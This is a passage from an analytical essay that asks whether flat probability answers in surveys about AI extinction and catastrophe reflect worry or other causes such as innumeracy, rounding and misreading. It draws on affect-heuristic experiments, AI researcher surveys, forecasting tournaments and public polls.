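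*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be far higher than that. One of the report's authors replied that asking people to predict the panel's verdict made it possible to reward accurate forecasts. But the institute accepted the criticism, and by 2 December it had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

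This kind of mistake can make beliefs look flatter than they are. Suppose a panellist expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20 per cent to choose it even if progress is slower. If *p* is the panellist's own probability of rapid progress, the average share they should expect is

share = 0.9 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

A panellist who gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance should predict a share of 27 per cent, and one who gives it a 20 per cent chance should predict 34 per cent. The second panellist thinks rapid progress is twice as likely, but an analyst who reads the shares as probabilities will see only a small difference.

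Shendruk changed the time period when repeating Hubinger's estimate, and headlines about the 2023 survey of AI researchers changed the outcome being estimated. According to Scientific American, the headlines gave a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, although the survey questions also covered outcomes that people would survive.

### Answering "how worried?"

Respondents asked how likely an event is may also answer with how worried they are about it. This differs from answering with how serious it would be, since someone can think extinction is the worst outcome imaginable without worrying about it. But if people report worry instead of likelihood, their misreading is itself emotional, and the affective explanation is correct for them.

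None of the evidence on misreading shows how common it is. The closest evidence comes from Grace and colleagues, who asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86 per cent of the researchers surveyed chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers can't separate these reasons. People who combine likelihood and severity when asked about concern might also do so when asked for a probability, but these researchers were asked only about concern, so considering severity was not a misreading.

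Misreading the question is only partly an alternative to worry as an explanation for flat answers. Suppose 30 people in 100 give flat answers because they misread the question, and 10 of those 30 are reporting how worried they feel instead of a probability. Only the other 20 are clear counterexamples to the worry explanation.

Misreading the question as "how worried?" also differs from using the affect heuristic, in which respondents know the question is about likelihood but estimate it from their dread. Asking respondents to repeat the question in their own words might reveal which of them misread it. If the interviewer then explains that the question is about likelihood, someone who was reporting worry may say 1 per cent instead of 10, while someone who was relying on dread may have no other estimate to give.

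Erin may also have relied on dread. Skipping the time limit can explain why she wrote 10 twice, but not why she chose 10. She may have weighed the arguments or simply pictured machines killing people. If an interviewer points out the time limits and she changes her answers to 2 per cent for ten years and 10 for a hundred, we will know that she distinguishes between the periods, but still not how she arrived at 10.

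## Telling worry apart from its rivals

Fear and misreading may both have shaped Erin's answers, but only fear should depend on the topic. In a survey about the future of Finnish grammar, Erin would have nothing to fear but would probably still overlook the time limit in the question.

### The pattern to expect from each cause

The table gives the pattern we should expect if only one cause were at work.

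| Cause | Shape of the answers | Who should be flattest | Effect of changing the format | Flat on dull topics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affect | Same for every period; same for every death toll only if dread is already at its maximum | The most worried | Small, unless the new format calls up a more vivid picture | Less than on frightening ones |
| Low effort | Copied or random numbers | People who rush or fail attention checks | Small, though a harder format may make it worse | Yes, if the questions are hard |
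| Innumeracy | Flat mainly for small chances and longer periods | People with low numeracy scores | Large, especially with familiar risks for comparison | Yes, for rare events |
| Rounding | Equal round numbers when beliefs are close together | People who use only tens | Asking for an exact number or a range separates the answers | Yes |
| Fifty-fifty answers | 50 every time | People who say they don't know | A printed scale removes many 50s but adds no knowledge | Yes |
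| Compression | Close together, but in the right order | People least sure of their answers | An easier format, or seeing the versions side by side, may spread them out | Yes |
| Misreading | Flat only for the part misread | People who can't restate the question | Clearer wording helps; replacing per cent with "1 in X" doesn't | Yes |

The last column looks the most useful, because dread is the only cause that should matter less when the topic is dull. People give compressed probabilities for share prices and inflation, so the other causes can flatten answers without dread. But dread may still add to the flattening when the topic is AI.

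Even dull topics may evoke feeling. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) had Swedish adults rate the risk and benefit of 64 activities, from taking cocaine to drinking tea. Activities that seemed riskier also tended to seem less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.85 across the activities. The correlation was −0.86 when separate groups rated risk and benefit, so people weren't just keeping their two answers consistent. Skagerlund and colleagues conclude that good and bad feelings guide judgments of ordinary things. They may be right, but part of the correlation reflects the facts, since cocaine really is riskier and less beneficial than tea.

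Changing the format does not cleanly separate the causes, because a format can also change how people feel. Peters, in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*, describes an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a mental patient. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41 per cent refused, compared with 21 per cent of those who read that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of doing so. Follow-up work found that the counts brought frightening images to mind, such as "some guy going crazy and killing someone", while the percentages produced fairly harmless ones.

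A change in feeling could therefore be part of the reason "1 in X" and a list of rare events so drastically lowered college graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction. But vivid images are an unlikely explanation, because the counts made the patient more frightening, while the estimates of extinction fell.

### From 50 to 57 per cent

In a hypothetical set of 200 surveys on AI risk, people answer mainly from worry in 100, and the rivals shape the answers in the other 100. If the probability of flat answers is 0.8 under worry and 0.6 under the rivals, 80 of the worry surveys and 60 of the others will be flat. Worry is the cause in 80 of these 140 flat surveys, so seeing flat answers raises the probability that worry is the cause from 50 to 57 per cent.

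A more sceptical reader who first gave worry a 20 per cent chance would end up at 25 per cent. In both cases the flat answers multiply the odds of worry by only 0.8/0.6, or 1.33.

Now suppose researchers also measure worry, and find that more worried people give flatter answers than calmer people with the same numeracy and effort. Suppose this link appears in 70 per cent of the flat surveys where worry is the cause and in 20 per cent of those where it isn't. That is 56 of the 80 surveys where worry is the cause and 12 of the 60 where it isn't, so finding the link raises the probability that worry is the cause to 56 in 68, or 82 per cent. If the researchers look for the link and don't find it, the probability falls to 24 in 72, or 33 per cent.

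All of these rates are invented. The link with worry is stronger evidence than flatness because it is 3.5 times as common when worry is the cause as when it isn't. It would still appear in some surveys where worry isn't the cause, partly because researchers can't hold numeracy perfectly constant. Two people with the same score on a four-question test may differ a good deal in ability, and the weaker one may both give flatter answers and worry more.

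### Feeling in place of numbers

The 200 surveys also rest on the doubtful assumption that each has a single cause. Peters argues that people who are bad with numbers rely more on other things when they decide, including emotions, mood and trust in experts. If so, low numeracy may be one of the conditions under which people judge mainly by affect.

*Numeracy and decision making* (2006), by Peters and colleagues, reports four experiments. In one, people could win a prize by drawing a coloured jellybean from a bowl of their choice. One bowl held 9 coloured beans and 91 white ones, and the other held 1 coloured and 9 white. The smaller bowl gave the better odds, 10 per cent against 9, but 33 per cent of the less numerate people chose the larger one, compared with 5 per cent of the highly numerate. Peters suggests that the sight of nine winning beans appealed to the less numerate, while the highly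 numerate had a clearer bad feeling about the worse odds.

In another experiment, people judged the danger posed by a mental patient. Some read that 10 per cent of similar patients would become violent, and others read that 10 out of 100 would. Highly numerate people saw about the same danger either way, but the less numerate saw less danger when they read the percentage. The experiment was small. Statistics in slides from Decision Research, where Peters worked, imply 46 participants. In a third experiment, people rated students' exam results, and the less numerate were more affected by whether they read "74% correct" or "26% incorrect".

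In the fourth experiment, people rated a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9. Adding a 5-cent loss if they didn't win made the bet worse, but highly numerate people found it more attractive, apparently because $9 feels like a lot next to 5 cents. Less numerate people rated both versions about the same. So numerate people use feelings too, but they seem to get more of those feelings from comparing numbers.

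Zhu and Feldman repeated all four experiments with 860 people on Mechanical Turk. When they split people into high and low numeracy, as Peters and colleagues had, they confirmed the results for the exam scores, jellybeans and bets, but not for the patient. When they used the full range of numeracy scores, they confirmed all four. Chambers (2023), in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, judged the replication broadly successful. The effects were small, though. For example, the link between numeracy and the choice of bowl was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

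These results are stronger evidence that numeracy is linked to decisions than that feeling plays a part. A person can choose the bowl with nine winning beans by ignoring the white beans, an arithmetic mistake that doesn't require emotion. Carelessness could also produce the link, since someone who clicks at random will do badly on the numeracy test and choose the worse bowl half the time.

It is also unclear whether numeracy itself matters. Peters reports that the exam-score results held up after allowing for self-reported SAT scores, a rough measure of intelligence. Skagerlund and colleagues tested 41 students and treated a stronger inverse link between a person's risk and benefit ratings as a sign of heavier reliance on feeling. Less numerate students showed a stronger link, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for intelligence.

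The remaining correlation, 0.32, was with cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first reaction. One test question is what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. With only 41 students, this is at best a hint that checking one's first thought does more than skill with numbers to protect against relying on feeling.

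According to *Beyond Comprehension*, a review of this research, more numerate people are less influenced by mood and more sensitive to different levels of risk. So if the least numerate people in a survey gave the flattest answers, either innumeracy or affect could explain the result.

### About five seconds per item

People may also rely more on feeling when they are rushed. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. Half had 5.2 seconds to answer each item, and the rest had no time limit. If people judge both risk and benefit from the same feeling, and rely on it more when hurried, the two ratings should be more negatively correlated under time pressure.

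The average correlation within a person was only a little stronger under time pressure (−0.45) than without it (−0.33), after the researchers left out cigarettes and solar power, which had extreme ratings. The difference fell just short of significance, even on a test that looked only for a change in the predicted direction. The two groups also worked at similar speeds. Hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per item and the others about 5.5, so even the unhurried group answered pretty fast.

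Still, carelessness would have weakened the correlation rather than strengthened it, because students who clicked at random would have given unrelated risk and benefit ratings. When people hurry, they seem to replace careful thought with something more systematic, which could be feeling or a rule of thumb such as "useful things are usually safe". Finucane and colleagues admit that they can't exclude such a rule.

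*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, the large replication of Finucane's work, repeated a different experiment, one without time pressure. The evidence for a link between haste and feeling is therefore much weaker than that for a link between judged risk and judged benefit.

If the links with numeracy and haste are both real, worry and its rivals work together, and there may be no good way to say which of them caused a flat answer. For example, flat answers might come from 20 in 100 calm, numerate people, 30 in 100 who are worried but numerate, 40 in 100 who are calm but innumerate, and 80 in 100 who are both worried and innumerate. Worry alone would then add 10 people and innumeracy alone 20, but the two together would add 60, and the extra 30 could not be attributed to either cause by itself.

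In this example, a panel of numerate experts would show only a weak effect of worry, while a sample of the public might show a strong one. Even if flat answers came mostly from people with poor numeracy, that would not refute the affective explanation, because feelings may influence those people's answers the most.

### A reply on behalf of worry

This gives a defender of the affective reading a strong reply. Copying, rounding and misreading explain why two answers match, and why so many end in 0 or 5, but not why the numbers are so high. Someone who copies their first answer, rounds, or skips half the question as Erin did must still get a number from somewhere. Perhaps the number comes from dread, and the rivals only keep it from changing. Carelessness and rounding also give no reason to expect flatter answers from worried people, so a survey that found this pattern would be evidence against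 those two explanations.

Experiments after the attacks of September 11th, 2001 give the defender good evidence that fear raises stated risks. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey that November in which 973 Americans judged the probability of terror-related events and of more routine risks, such as violent crime, over the following 12 months. *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (The Washington Post, 2003) reported that people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20 per cent, and the average American's at 48 per cent. If the 20 per cent had been right, terrorists would have directly affected more than 50 million people.

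The survey was also an experiment. The researchers used news clips that had aroused particular emotions in pilot tests, a method one of them explains in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008). *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that fear raised people's estimates of risk and anger lowered them. Because the researchers induced the emotions, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation would be.

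But anger complicates the affective reading. *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) found that angry people's estimates of risk resembled those of happy people more than those of fearful ones, so feeling bad doesn't always raise a probability estimate. Someone who is angry at AI companies may give a lower figure than someone who is afraid of what they are building. A survey that measures only "negative feelings about AI" would therefore mix two emotions with opposite effects.

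The rival explanations can also account for high numbers better than the defender allows. Random answers and fifty-fifty answers both average 50, close to the 48 per cent that people gave the average American. Even six weak causes can together flatten many answers. If each independently flattened the answers of 15 per cent of respondents, 62 per cent would be affected by at least one. None of these causes explains the effect of the news clips, so the defender is right that fear can raise a stated probability.

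But fear can raise probabilities without flattening them. Suppose a calm respondent would give 1 per cent for one outcome and 10 per cent for another. If fear doubles both, the answers become 2 and 20, and the second is still ten times the first. If fear adds 10 percentage points to both, they become 11 and 20, and the second is less than twice the first. The terrorism survey covered only the next 12 months, so it can't show whether fear makes people less sensitive to the length of the period.

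*Feeling the numbers* (2014) comes closer. People decided whether to insure an object against various stated probabilities of loss. They gave small probabilities too much weight, and more so when the object's description aroused feeling, which the researchers attributed to fear. The difference disappeared when people first thought about how they would cope with the loss and what good might come of it. This suggests that fear can make people less responsive to probabilities and that calming them can reverse the effect. But the participants were buying insurance at stated probabilities, which is very different from estimating the probability of extinction themselves.

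### Worry that follows from a belief

Frank, an engineer, spends months reading about AI and concludes that it has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Then he starts to worry and sleeps badly. His worry and his probability are both high, but the probability came first.

Frank's answers are also flat. He thinks that any AI able to kill a tenth of humanity would kill the rest, and that the danger will come within ten years or not at all, so he answers 20 per cent to every version of the question. A researcher who compared him with a calmer person of equal numeracy and effort would find that the more worried person gave flatter answers, even though worry hadn't influenced any of the answers.

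People like Frank weaken the evidence in the example of the 200 surveys. Suppose that, because of them, the link between worry and flatness appears in 30 of the 60 flat surveys where worry isn't the cause, instead of 12. Then, if a flat survey shows the link, the probability that worry is the cause falls from 82 to 65 per cent.

Research on the affect heuristic gives reason to expect that feelings will follow beliefs. In their other experiment, Finucane and colleagues had 213 students in Oregon rate the risks and benefits of three technologies, read a short text and rate them again. One text said that nuclear power had a good safety record. Students who read it lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text didn't mention benefits. According to the researchers, the new belief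 about risk improved the students' overall feeling about nuclear power, and that feeling then raised their rating of its benefits. Frank's worry could follow from his reading in the same way.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* repeated this experiment with 1,552 people and got mostly the same results. But telling people that a technology had few benefits lowered their opinion of its benefits without making it seem riskier. If people judge risk by an overall feeling, a less attractive technology should have seemed more dangerous. Perhaps news of low benefits doesn't stir much feeling. The researchers also stress that neither they nor Finucane's group showed that feeling is what makes a change in one rating affect the other.

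Fischhoff and colleagues' survey shows how hard it is to separate fear from belief outside the laboratory. Whether people lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to their judgments of terror risks but not of routine risks. This is evidence against carelessness or a general habit of writing high numbers, either of which should have affected answers about crime as well as terrorism. But people near New York had reason both to be more afraid and to believe that terrorists were more likely to attack there.

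Worry and flatness can also go together because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. Someone who gives 1 per cent for ten years can give nearly ten times as much for a hundred, as a constant risk would require, but someone who gives 50 per cent can at most double it. People who give high probabilities must therefore look flatter when a researcher measures flatness by the ratio of the two answers, and they are likely to be more worried too. A researcher could avoid this by comparing only people who gave similar figures for ten years. But if fear raised those figures, the comparison would also hide part of fear's effect.

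## Flat and non-flat answers in actual AI surveys

The widely quoted 5 per cent chance that AI researchers give to human extinction is a good example of a flat median. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the extinction question and gave each researcher one at random. Every version asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

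| Cause and period in the question | Researchers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |
| Human inability to control AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |

The standard deviation is large, meaning the answers spread widely around the mean. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the general question ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

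### A difference in the wrong direction

The general question includes the outcomes in the two narrower versions, so neither version should get a higher figure. The version with the time limit got a slightly lower mean than the general question, but the version about control got a higher mean and twice the median.

To see whether a gap between two means is more than luck, we can compare it with its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would produce between two random groups with the same views. If *s* is a group's standard deviation and *n* the number of people in it,

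standard error = √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

For the version about control, the standard error of the difference between the means is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 percentage points. The means differ by 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100 surveys. For the time limit, the gap is 1.8 points and the standard error is 1.1 points, a ratio of 1.7. Chance would produce a gap of that size in about one in ten surveys.

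The gap between the loss-of-control question and the general one had already appeared in 2022, when 162 researchers put the probability of extinction through loss of control at 20.5 per cent on average and 149 others put the probability of extinction through AI advances at 15.7 per cent. That difference is only 1.8 standard errors, but combining the two years raises it to 3.2, so the gap is very probably real.

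Here the answers changed with the wording, in a direction that would be incoherent if one person gave both. Affect could explain this, because "human inability to control" AI gives people something to picture, and a more vivid picture should arouse more dread. But naming a cause may just remind people of a route to disaster that the general question didn't bring to mind.

Some researchers may also have misread the question by taking the loss of control for granted. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that humans lose control of AI, and a 50 per cent chance of extinction if they do. The right answer is 10 per cent, but someone who assumes control is lost will write 50. If one researcher in twelve made that mistake, the mean would rise by 3.3 points, about the size of the whole gap. Grace and colleagues suspect misunderstandings elsewhere in the survey. When they asked how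 much less AI would have progressed with half the funding or half the researcher effort, surprisingly many people answered 0 or 100 per cent.

The small effect of the hundred-year limit needs less explaining. The mean answer was 14.4 per cent with the limit, which is 89 per cent of the 16.2 per cent without it. AI Impacts treats the similar answers as a sign that the result is robust, while a defender of the affective reading could treat them as a sign of worry. But someone who had thought the question through might also give nearly the same number to both versions. The researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2047, so anyone who expects the danger to arrive with such machines should put most of it within the next hundred years. Comparing ten years with a hundred would have been a much harder test, but Grace and colleagues didn't ask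 about extinction within ten years.

### Ten people and a median

Much of the difference between the medians comes from rounding. Depending on the version, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. The 51.4 per cent must belong to the version about control, which had a median of 10, because that median requires at least half the answers to be 10 or higher. In a group of 661, 51.4 per cent is 340 people, nine more than the 331 needed. If ten of them had written 5 instead of 10, the median would probably have been 5, the same as in the other two versions.

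The median also did not show a change when researchers divided 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the mean probability fell from 14 to 9 per cent, but the median stayed at 5 per cent.

The same few values appear when Grace and colleagues divide the researchers into groups. The median probability of extinction was 5 percent among researchers in universities, among those in industry, and among those who had studied in North America or Europe. It was 10 percent among those who had studied in Asia.

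The lower answers may have depended on the time limit after all. Grace and colleagues report a gap between the 25th and 75th percentile answers of 19 points for the general question and 19.9 for the version limited to 100 years. Since people favour round numbers, the answers at these percentiles were most likely 1% and 20% for the general question, and 0.1% and 20% for the limited version. If so, the 25th percentile answer was a tenth as high with the time limit, although the median was the same.

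That difference is weak evidence that the time limit mattered, because a small group choosing between 0.1 and 1 could have caused it by chance. It is better evidence about numeracy. If the lower value really was 0.1, about a quarter of the researchers who saw the time limit answered 0.1 per cent or less, so they can't have been limited to whole numbers when expressing small chances.

### When the answers must add up to 100

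The mean of 9 per cent for extremely bad outcomes is well below the 14.4 to 19.4 per cent for the three extinction questions. Part of the reason may be that people with no opinion inflate it less. Someone with no opinion who is asked for a single probability may write 50, but someone who has to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes will more naturally give each 20. If a tenth of researchers had no opinion, their answers would add 5 points to the mean in the first case and only 2 in the second.

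But this can hardly explain the whole difference. The mean was 7.2 points higher on the general extinction question, so about 24 per cent of researchers would have to write 50 on that question and 20 on the other. Having to leave room for good outcomes probably lowered other people's answers too.

The five outcomes also provide some evidence about severity, which the extinction questions never varied. Among researchers in both universities and industry, the median probability was 15 per cent for "on balance bad" outcomes and 5 per cent for extremely bad ones. Researchers evidently didn't give every bad outcome the same number, but they saw the whole list at once, which made the outcomes easy to tell apart.

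In 2023, as in 2016, respondents gave different probabilities for different periods when shown two together. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of AI being vastly better than humans at all professions rose from 10 per cent within two years of machines overtaking humans to 60 per cent within thirty years.

Nearly everyone answered both the question about five outcomes and one of the extinction questions. The raw data are public, so anyone could compare each researcher's two numbers, which would come closer to a within-person test than comparing medians. Matching numbers would still be hard to interpret, because only the question about outcomes includes the assumption that the machines will exist.

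### Where 5 per cent might come from

Some critics suspect that researchers who write 5 per cent really mean a tiny chance. In its FAQ on the surveys, AI Impacts replies that someone who believes 0.0001 per cent and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1. If 5 stood for less than 1, it would also be hard to say what the many answers of 10 or 50 meant. This is a good reply about people who had a tiny probability in mind, but it doesn't rule out that others had no particular probability in mind and chose 5 because it sounded about right.

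There is some evidence for such a default. Among researchers who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction was 5 per cent, the same as among all respondents. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this". Such people are unlikely to have felt much dread of extinction or carefully considered its probability before the survey, though the question might have frightened them when they read it.

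Researchers who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9 per cent. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think more about AI because it concerns them, so we can't tell whether thinking raised their probabilities. They also report that 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. This contradicts the median of 5 per cent they report for apparently the same group and question, so the 71 per cent figure is best left aside.

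The survey's wording may lead people to put the risk well above zero. Thomas Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part. Scientific American reports that he argued the wording inherently promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. If he is right, every version of the question could push people towards similar numbers, whether or not they are worried.

People may also have read the number somewhere. Kauk put the general extinction question to 241 language models, usually five times each, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among researchers. About 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what humans have written. People who have read the same material may echo it too. But Kauk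 asked only one version of the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would also answer 10 per cent for a shorter period or a milder disaster.

Later results from the researchers themselves would help. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still announcing the results as "coming soon", and Kauk's comparison in November 2026 still used the 2023 figures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, which someone could hold whether they gave a probability of 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

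### A tenth of humanity or everyone

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked participants to forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance that it would cause human extinction by the same date. The invented respondent at the beginning gave both outcomes 10 per cent.

| Group | Median for catastrophe | Median for extinction | Ratio |
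|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | about 12% | about 3% | 4 |
| Superforecasters | about 2% | about 0.4% | 5 |

Neither group's medians are flat. Rounding can exaggerate a small difference, as it may have done between the researchers' medians of 5 and 10, but it can't easily produce a fourfold or fivefold difference. A few people could move a median from 12 to 3 while everyone else repeated their first answer, but only if hardly anyone had answered between 3 and 12, which is unlikely when experts disagree as much as these did.

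The experts' figures were six to eight times as high as the superforecasters', but the two groups nearly agreed on how likely the outcomes were relative to each other. So answers that vary sensibly with severity can still be too high or too low overall. The tournament's results are therefore evidence against flat answers among these forecasters, but much weaker evidence on whether worry affects the overall level of their answers.

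Participants also saw both outcomes and had months to debate the questions. A researcher who has about 15 minutes for an entire survey and sees a single extinction question has much less reason to think about how far extinction differs from a lesser disaster.

### Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They estimated the chance that more than a tenth of the people alive would die within five years in a catastrophe that AI directly caused. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these probabilities:

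| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts' figure for 2100 is 25 times their figure for 2030 if progress is slow, and ten times if it is rapid. A constant risk that reached 1 per cent by the end of 2030 would reach about 5 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100. The experts' figures for rapid progress are close to these until 2050 and somewhat lower after that. Some experts may think the danger will be greatest in the coming decades.

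The panel also gave different probabilities to different levels of harm. Experts gave a median chance of 62 per cent to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. That is more than 12 times the chance they gave to a global catastrophe by the same date, even if progress is rapid. In the rapid scenario, they gave a 15 per cent chance to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10 per cent to one caused by AI, which is the correct order because the first category includes the second.

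Someone might write 1, 5 and 10 without any calculation, even though these answers look considered. A person who sees three dates in a row knows that the probabilities should rise, and can move up to the next familiar number each time. Rising medians therefore don't prove careful reasoning, just as flat ones don't prove worry. The experts' written reasons do suggest more thought. Many argued, for example, that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

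The Forecasting Research Institute could test this with the answers it already has. It divided each person's probability of a catastrophe from AI by their probability of one from any cause, and took the median of those ratios to find out how much of the total risk people attribute to AI. It could also calculate the ratio between each person's figures for 2030 and 2100, which would show how many experts gave flat answers.

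### Whether AI will have experiences

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the 2024 survey whose percentage scale left little room for very small probabilities, asked whether AI systems can perceive and feel, in the sense that there is something it is like to be one. This is a less alarming subject than extinction. The researchers surveyed 582 people who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. About half of each group had to give probabilities for three dates.

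| Chance that such a system exists | In 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| AI researchers, mean | 12.5% | 34% | 61.1% |
| American public, median | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| American public, mean | 16.3% | 36.2% | 57.6% |

Both groups' answers rose steeply with time, although people were not very sure of their forecasts. On a scale from 0 to 100, researchers reported a median confidence of 51 and the public 52. Doubt may have compressed the answers somewhat, but they still differed widely between dates. Respondents who were asked to name years for given probabilities also expected the chance to grow. In both groups, the median year was 2030 for a 10 per cent chance and 2050 for a 50 per cent chance.

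The public's answers about 2024, with a standard deviation of 23.7, had almost the same median, mean and spread as AI researchers' answers to the general extinction question. The match is partly a coincidence, since the people and questions were different. But it shows that answers can have a low median and a much higher mean even when the question isn't about human extinction. A minority who believe that AI already has experiences, or who give high numbers for other reasons, can produce the same pattern.

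*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* is imperfect as an unemotional comparison, because 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them. Everyone who gave probabilities also saw all three dates, so the survey shows that ordinary people can vary their answers with time when they see the dates together. It does not show that they would do so if each person saw only one date.

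### Polls that use words

Most recent polls of the American public can't show flat probabilities, because they ask for answers in words rather than numbers. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025. In that poll, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least one person in ten must therefore have answered the two questions differently, so some people distinguished between losing control and being destroyed even with only a few words to choose from.

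Verbal answers are harder to interpret when a scale mixes likelihood with seriousness. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from September 2026. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent "significant" and 26 per cent moderate. "Almost certain" describes a probability, but someone who gives the end of humanity a 5 per cent chance may well call that a significant risk because so much is at stake.

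Other polls ask what should happen. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 per cent of Americans chose "too fast" in an October 2026 poll, and that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These results show plenty of concern, but they don't show how people would answer if asked for percentages over ten-year and hundred-year periods.

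The expert panel's organisers also asked members of the public for the chance of an AI event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public's median answer was 35 per cent, compared with 62 for experts and 70 for superforecasters. Yet more than half of the adults in the YouGov poll had called the destruction of humanity likely. The two samples were different, and some of the YouGov respondents may expect it after 2050, but it seems that many people use "likely" for something they would not put above 50 per cent.

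The same result suggests that the public's percentages don't measure dread. If they did, ordinary Americans would have to dread AI less than superforecasters do. It is more plausible that superforecasters gave higher estimates because they know how often large systems fail, and because 24 years is plenty of time for one such failure to kill 50 people.

### The measurements that are missing

None of these surveys reports worry, numeracy and stated probabilities for the same people, so we can't check whether worried respondents give flatter answers than calm ones who are equally good with numbers. Some groups we would expect to include worried people do give high numbers. The Harvard audience's mean, for example, was about three times the researchers'. But Kestin and Soares attribute much of that difference to who chose to attend and to changes in the question.

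Grace and colleagues have some of the necessary data. Nearly all of the 1,345 researchers who rated how much concern AI scenarios deserve also gave a probability of extinction, so it would be easy to check whether the two are correlated. But the concern a scenario deserves is different from the worry a person feels, and no numeracy test accompanied the questions. Each researcher also answered only one of the extinction questions, so there is no direct measure of how flat that person's answers were.

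### The public, the researchers and the forecasters

The evidence is thinnest for the general public. When people see several dates together, they give higher probabilities for later ones, both for AI with experiences and, in the survey of 395 Americans, for human extinction. In the "1 in X" experiment, their estimates of tiny risks also changed greatly with the response format. If a survey of the public produces flat answers about AI catastrophe, the first explanations to check are innumeracy and low effort, along with whether each person saw more than one version of the question. Worry may well contribute, since the polls find so much of it, but no result here shows that it flattens the answers.

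AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent both with and without a hundred-year limit, which needs no emotional explanation. Most of the danger could reasonably fall within the century, different people answered the two versions, and rounding keeps the median at 5. A shared sense that 5 per cent is a sensible number probably helps too. The higher figure for loss of control is the one result that dread might explain better than rounding or low effort can, but here the answers changed rather than staying flat, and a few misreadings could have caused the change.

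Superforecasters' answers offer almost no support for the affective reading because, as a group, their answers are not flat. Their median probability of extinction from AI is about a fifth of their median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and they use small decimals without trouble. This doesn't prove that their forecasts are accurate, since practice may make them good at giving different numbers to different questions even when they know little about either.
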